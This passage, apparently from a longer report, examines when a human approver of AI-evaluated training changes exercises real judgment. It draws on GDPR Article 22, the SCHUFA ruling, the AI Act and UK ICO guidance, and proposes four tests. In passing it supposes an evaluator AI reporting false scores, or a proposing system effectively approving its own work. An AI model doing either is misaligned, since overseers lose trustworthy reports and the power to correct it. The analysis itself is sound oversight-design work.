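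Hardwig also notes that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, each number came from people who could explain it. If one AI runs the tests, another grades them and a third summarises the grades, there may be no such person. The logs may still contain the evidence, but somebody has to read enough of them to check whether they support the summary.

### How European law draws the line

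Data protection law has dealt with a version of this problem for years. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent.

Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign every result. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". An employee who routinely applies automatic results without actually influencing them does not provide that oversight.

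The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

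The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, and the bank generally could not.

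The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By the same reasoning, calling an AI's report "advice" would not settle whether an approver had made the decision. The finding concerned refusals after low scores, but for training changes it matters more how often approvers refuse proposals that the AI has cleared. An approver who automatically refuses whatever the AI rejects, but carefully examines everything it clears, still uses their own judgment before every approval.

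The EU may soon amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise among member states that keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the May draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, specify criteria for decisions based on profiling. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, but *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that final talks had to wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own.

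Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do, so a system could comply even if its overseer never disagreed with it. These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law in force since July 2026 postpones most of them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

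### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in effect since 5 February 2026, as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Under the amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular cases meet this test.

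The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft criteria in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it is still possible to change it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

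The reviewer should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any particular decision. But the ICO treats the automatic application of a simple rule as a human decision if a person set the rule. For example, a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, even though a machine accepts or rejects each card. By contrast, a system that judges whether someone would be a risky tenant makes its own decision, because it has to evaluate the person.

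Companies do not always accurately describe how much people are involved in their decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved.

### How far these rules carry over

The GDPR and its British counterpart protect individuals from decisions based on their personal data. Approving a training change is not a decision about a particular person, so these rules would not normally cover it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, but not the evaluation of new AI models.

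The main ideas are still useful, since the approver of a training change also needs authority, competence and some actual influence, and must be involved at the right time. The rules may be too lenient in one respect, because someone denied a loan by an automated decision can ask a person to reconsider it, while people harmed by a dangerous model may have no remedy. The ICO's demand for a review of every decision would be too strict for thousands of small code changes but is reasonable for a flagship training run.

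### Four tests of human judgment

The philosophical and legal arguments suggest four tests, each of which needs some interpretation.

Sign-off is human judgment only if the person could have decided otherwise, which requires the power to refuse and enough information to know when to use it. This condition is far from sufficient, because a power to refuse can be purely formal. The British monarch, for example, can formally refuse assent to a bill but by convention grants it.

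**The person sometimes does overrule the AI.** Ordinary records are a poor guide to this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the AI rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. It clears 860 proposals, of which five are bad. Even a perfect approver would overrule one clearance in 172 on average, and would have a 56 per cent chance of agreeing with 100 in a row. So an approver who never disagrees with a good evaluator might still be judging every case.

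Experiments are more informative about how much approvers rely on the AI. Staff could take a set of old proposals and reverse the AI's recommendation on half of them, chosen at random, without changing the evidence. If approvers accept 95 per cent of the proposals marked "approve" and 15 per cent of otherwise similar ones marked "refuse", the recommendation mostly determines their decisions. If the figures are 70 and 60 per cent, the evidence matters more. Unlike a test of accuracy, this experiment does not require staff to know which proposals are good. Even a strong effect would not show that following the AI is unreasonable, since the AI may have an excellent record.

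**The person chose the questions and standards.** An approver might decide to accept the step labels if they add at least three points on 500 fresh questions and no score on a test of dangerous abilities rises by more than two points. An AI that applies this rule is like the machine that rejects payment cards. If the rule is to approve unless there is "serious cause for concern", the AI has to judge what is serious. The approver should also set the standard with the particular proposal in mind. Writing a general rule a year earlier is closer to designing the system, which the ICO does not count.

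**The person can give reasons beyond the AI's verdict.** For example, they might approve step labels because the gain disappeared when someone shuffled them. "The evaluator cleared it" is only a reason to trust the evaluator. Approvers can memorise a summary, so a colleague should ask them a question the summary does not answer. It also helps if approvers know things the AI did not consider. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) recommends this for recruitment, where software might count years of experience while a person assesses skills that an application form cannot capture.

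A sensible standard for human judgment would always require the approver to have real power to refuse. The approver should also either have set specific criteria for the proposal or be able to defend the decision from the evidence. How often the approver disagrees with the AI helps show whether they meet this standard, but the standard would not require any particular rate of disagreement.

### The tests applied to four reviews

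The table applies the tests to four ways of reviewing the labelling proposal. In each, the approver has the formal power to stop the run.

| What the AI does | Could the approver see grounds to refuse? | Would they depart from the AI's view? | Who chose the questions and standards? | Do they have reasons beyond a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tests that the approver designed | Yes | The AI gives no view | The approver | Yes |
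| Designs and runs the tests, and the approver studies the design and results | Yes | The AI gives no view on approval | The AI chose the questions and the approver the standards | Yes, if they can defend the tests |
| Grades the evidence and writes a case for and against, and the approver reads both and some of the logs | Sometimes | Possibly on individual findings | Mostly the AI | Only if the logs supply some |
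| Recommends approval in a one-page summary | Rarely | Only if they know something it left out | The AI | No |

When the AI only runs tests that the approver designed, the sign-off is human judgment. This is true even if the score alone determines the result, because the approver used judgment to choose the test and set the pass mark beforehand. The decision can still be wrong if, for example, the approver forgot to test for persuasive but unsound reasoning or the AI reported false scores.

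An approver who studies tests that an AI designed is like an examiner who reviews a colleague's exam paper before using it. Accepting the AI's tests can be a judgment, provided the approver considers what is missing. A good sign is that the approver added a test, for example on legal arguments as well as mathematics, or can explain why they didn't need to.

Sign-off based on opposing arguments is a borderline case. The approver makes the final choice, but the AI has decided which facts appear on either side and how serious each one is. If neither side mentions that the labelling model and the flagship share a base model, the approver can weigh everything on the page without considering it. Reading the logs helps only if the approver, not the AI, chooses which parts to read, for example by picking ten discarded runs at random and asking why the system dropped them.

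When the approver sees only a one-page recommendation from the AI, the AI makes the decision in nearly every approval, because the approver usually has nothing else to go on. The approver might refuse for a reason of their own, such as news of a security breach that the AI did not have, and that refusal would be human judgment.

A developer may still want to use one-page recommendations for minor work. An approver could study the evaluator's record and decide that the evaluator may clear changes to training code that leave the code's output identical. That would be a human judgment about the evaluator and a type of change, and the developer should record it as delegation instead of collecting a signature for each change. The approver would have to limit the delegation and review it whenever the evaluator or the proposing system changed. If the proposing system had built the evaluator, the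 delegation would amount to letting that system approve its own work.
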